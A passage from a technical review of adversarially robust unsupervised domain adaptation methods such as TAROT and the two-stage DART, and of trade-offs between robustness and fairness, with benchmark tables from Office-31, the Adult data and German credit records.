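At δ = v = −1 the value is 0.8, and neither player can raise it by moving alone. But if both move to 1, the value rises to 1.2, so the inner maximisation error at the first point is 0.4.

The discriminator can also fall behind. It has more changes to track than in ordinary domain adaptation, because the attacked images change whenever the encoder or the task head does. Two-speed theory suggests giving the discriminator larger steps than the encoder. AFD does the reverse, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the discriminator and 0.5 for the encoder's separate step, although learning rates for different losses are not directly comparable.

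With a fixed discriminator, the search for δ still splits into one search per image. If DART measures the divergence with maximum mean discrepancy or covariance matching instead, the search no longer splits, because each image's contribution depends on the others in the batch.

TAROT simplifies the inner problem by reusing attacks. It replaces the discriminator with the second task head from margin disparity, which is trained to disagree with the main head on attacked target images. PGD creates these images by attacking only the main head, using a teacher's pseudo-labels. This avoids a separate attack search, but the attacks do not maximise the disagreement in the bound.

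Yang and colleagues compared TAROT with PGD training on pseudo-labels alone. Both methods started from an encoder already trained for robustness on ImageNet. Without that pretraining, accuracy fell sharply at larger budgets. The table gives average target accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Dataset and budget | Pseudo-labels alone | TAROT |
|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 16/255 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
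| Office-Home, 16/255 | 44.4 | 46.8 |
| VisDA, 8/255 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| DomainNet, 4/255 | 19.6 | 22.2 |

The second head helped most on Office-Home and DomainNet. On VisDA's source images, TAROT scored 51.2 per cent and the simpler method 24.1, but only TAROT had trained on the source labels. Combining the games also meant tuning a weight on the source and alignment terms, and its best value ranged from 0.05 on Office-31 to 1 on DomainNet.

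### Separating adaptation from robust training

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, argue that the two kinds of training interfere with each other. Many combined methods require a network to give the same prediction for a clean target image and its attacked version. Without a label to anchor them, both predictions can move towards a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues call this entanglement, and avoid it by playing the games one after the other. Their method

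1. trains an ordinary domain adaptation model and freezes it as the teacher;
2. trains a second network to match the teacher's clean predictions on both clean and attacked target images, giving more weight to images on which the teacher is confident.

The second network also matches the teacher's features on clean images. The method is called Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training, also shortened to DART, but it is unrelated to the 2024 method. Its theory adds a clean-accuracy term to the teacher bound:

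clean error + attacked error ≤ disagreement on clean images + disagreement under attack + 2 × teacher's error

Both disagreements are measured against the frozen teacher, so reducing one does not change the target for the other. The drawback is that the teacher's mistakes remain in the bound.

With a CDAN teacher on Office-31, the two-step method reached 88.0 per cent clean accuracy and 84.9 per cent under AutoAttack. Adding TRADES directly to CDAN gave 78.8 and 32.8 per cent. These figures probably overstate the method's robustness, because Huang and colleagues tested it on the same target images they used for training. Their attacks also seem weak. The undefended CDAN kept 12.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while Yang and colleagues measured zero for a comparable undefended model. On one transfer, accuracy was 94.7 per cent under a simpler attack, higher than the clean accuracy of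 94.1. A true worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged.

*A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses two stages and does not rely on a domain discriminator. The first stage starts from CLIP's image encoder and trains a classifier on attacked source images. The second adds target images with confident pseudo-labels, gradually lowering the confidence required, and trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

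### Robustness and fairness

Robust training can make a classifier less fair. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) showed that such training can create large differences between classes in both clean and robust accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists possible causes, including classes that are harder to learn and biases from pretraining.

Fairness can also reduce robustness. Tran, Zhu and colleagues trace this largely to how far each group lies from the decision boundary in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022). Suppose the input is one number, and the majority group has negatives at −2 and positives at 2, while the minority group has negatives at −3 and positives at −1. A boundary at 0 misclassifies only the minority's positives. Moving it to −1.5 classifies everyone correctly, but the majority's negatives are now 0.5 from the boundary instead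 of 2. An attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.6 can then flip the classification of both the majority's negatives and the minority's positives.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured both effects on the Adult census data. They combined PGD training with the limit

(men's average predicted probability − women's)² ≤ τ

After each pass through the data, their program adds the left side minus τ to a penalty weight, which cannot fall below zero. The weight therefore acts as a second inner player, rising while the model exceeds the limit and falling while it is below the limit.

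The attacker could change six numeric columns by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The table gives results for a small neural network with τ = 0.015, which allows a difference of about 0.12 in average probability. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, in per cent. The gap is the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, in percentage points.

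| Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Gap, clean | Gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 | 62.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| PGD | 77.5 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| PGD with the limit | 74.3 | 71.1 | 10.0 | 9.6 |

Robust training stopped the attack from widening the gap much, but it hardly changed the gap on clean data. The limit nearly halved the clean-data gap and lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points. The PGD-trained network gave high-earning men a positive prediction 8.7 points more often than high-earning women, and adding the limit reversed this to 8.7 points more often for the women, although the reversed figure varied by about 5 points between runs.

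Rivas and Frank did not test the limit without PGD training, so their results do not show whether robustness makes parity harder to achieve. Their attacker tried only to cause errors, not to widen the gap. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) studies attackers who target fairness. It argues that robustness against the two kinds of attack is aligned, but that enforcing fairness on clean data may not preserve it under attack.

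Evidence on combining robustness with censoring is scarcer. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) study institutions that hold different columns of data about the same people. Their method trains an adversary to detect a sensitive attribute from columns that act as proxies for it. It also edits other columns to imitate a change in that attribute, and penalises the model if its prediction changes.

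On German credit records, a newly trained attacker predicted the sensitive attribute, age, with 57.9 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with about 62 per cent for the other methods and 50 per cent for guessing. An attack on the predictions succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for ordinary censoring. Privacy and robustness improved together here, but the attack could alter only the columns that the method edits during training, so the penalty had already trained the model to resist similar changes.
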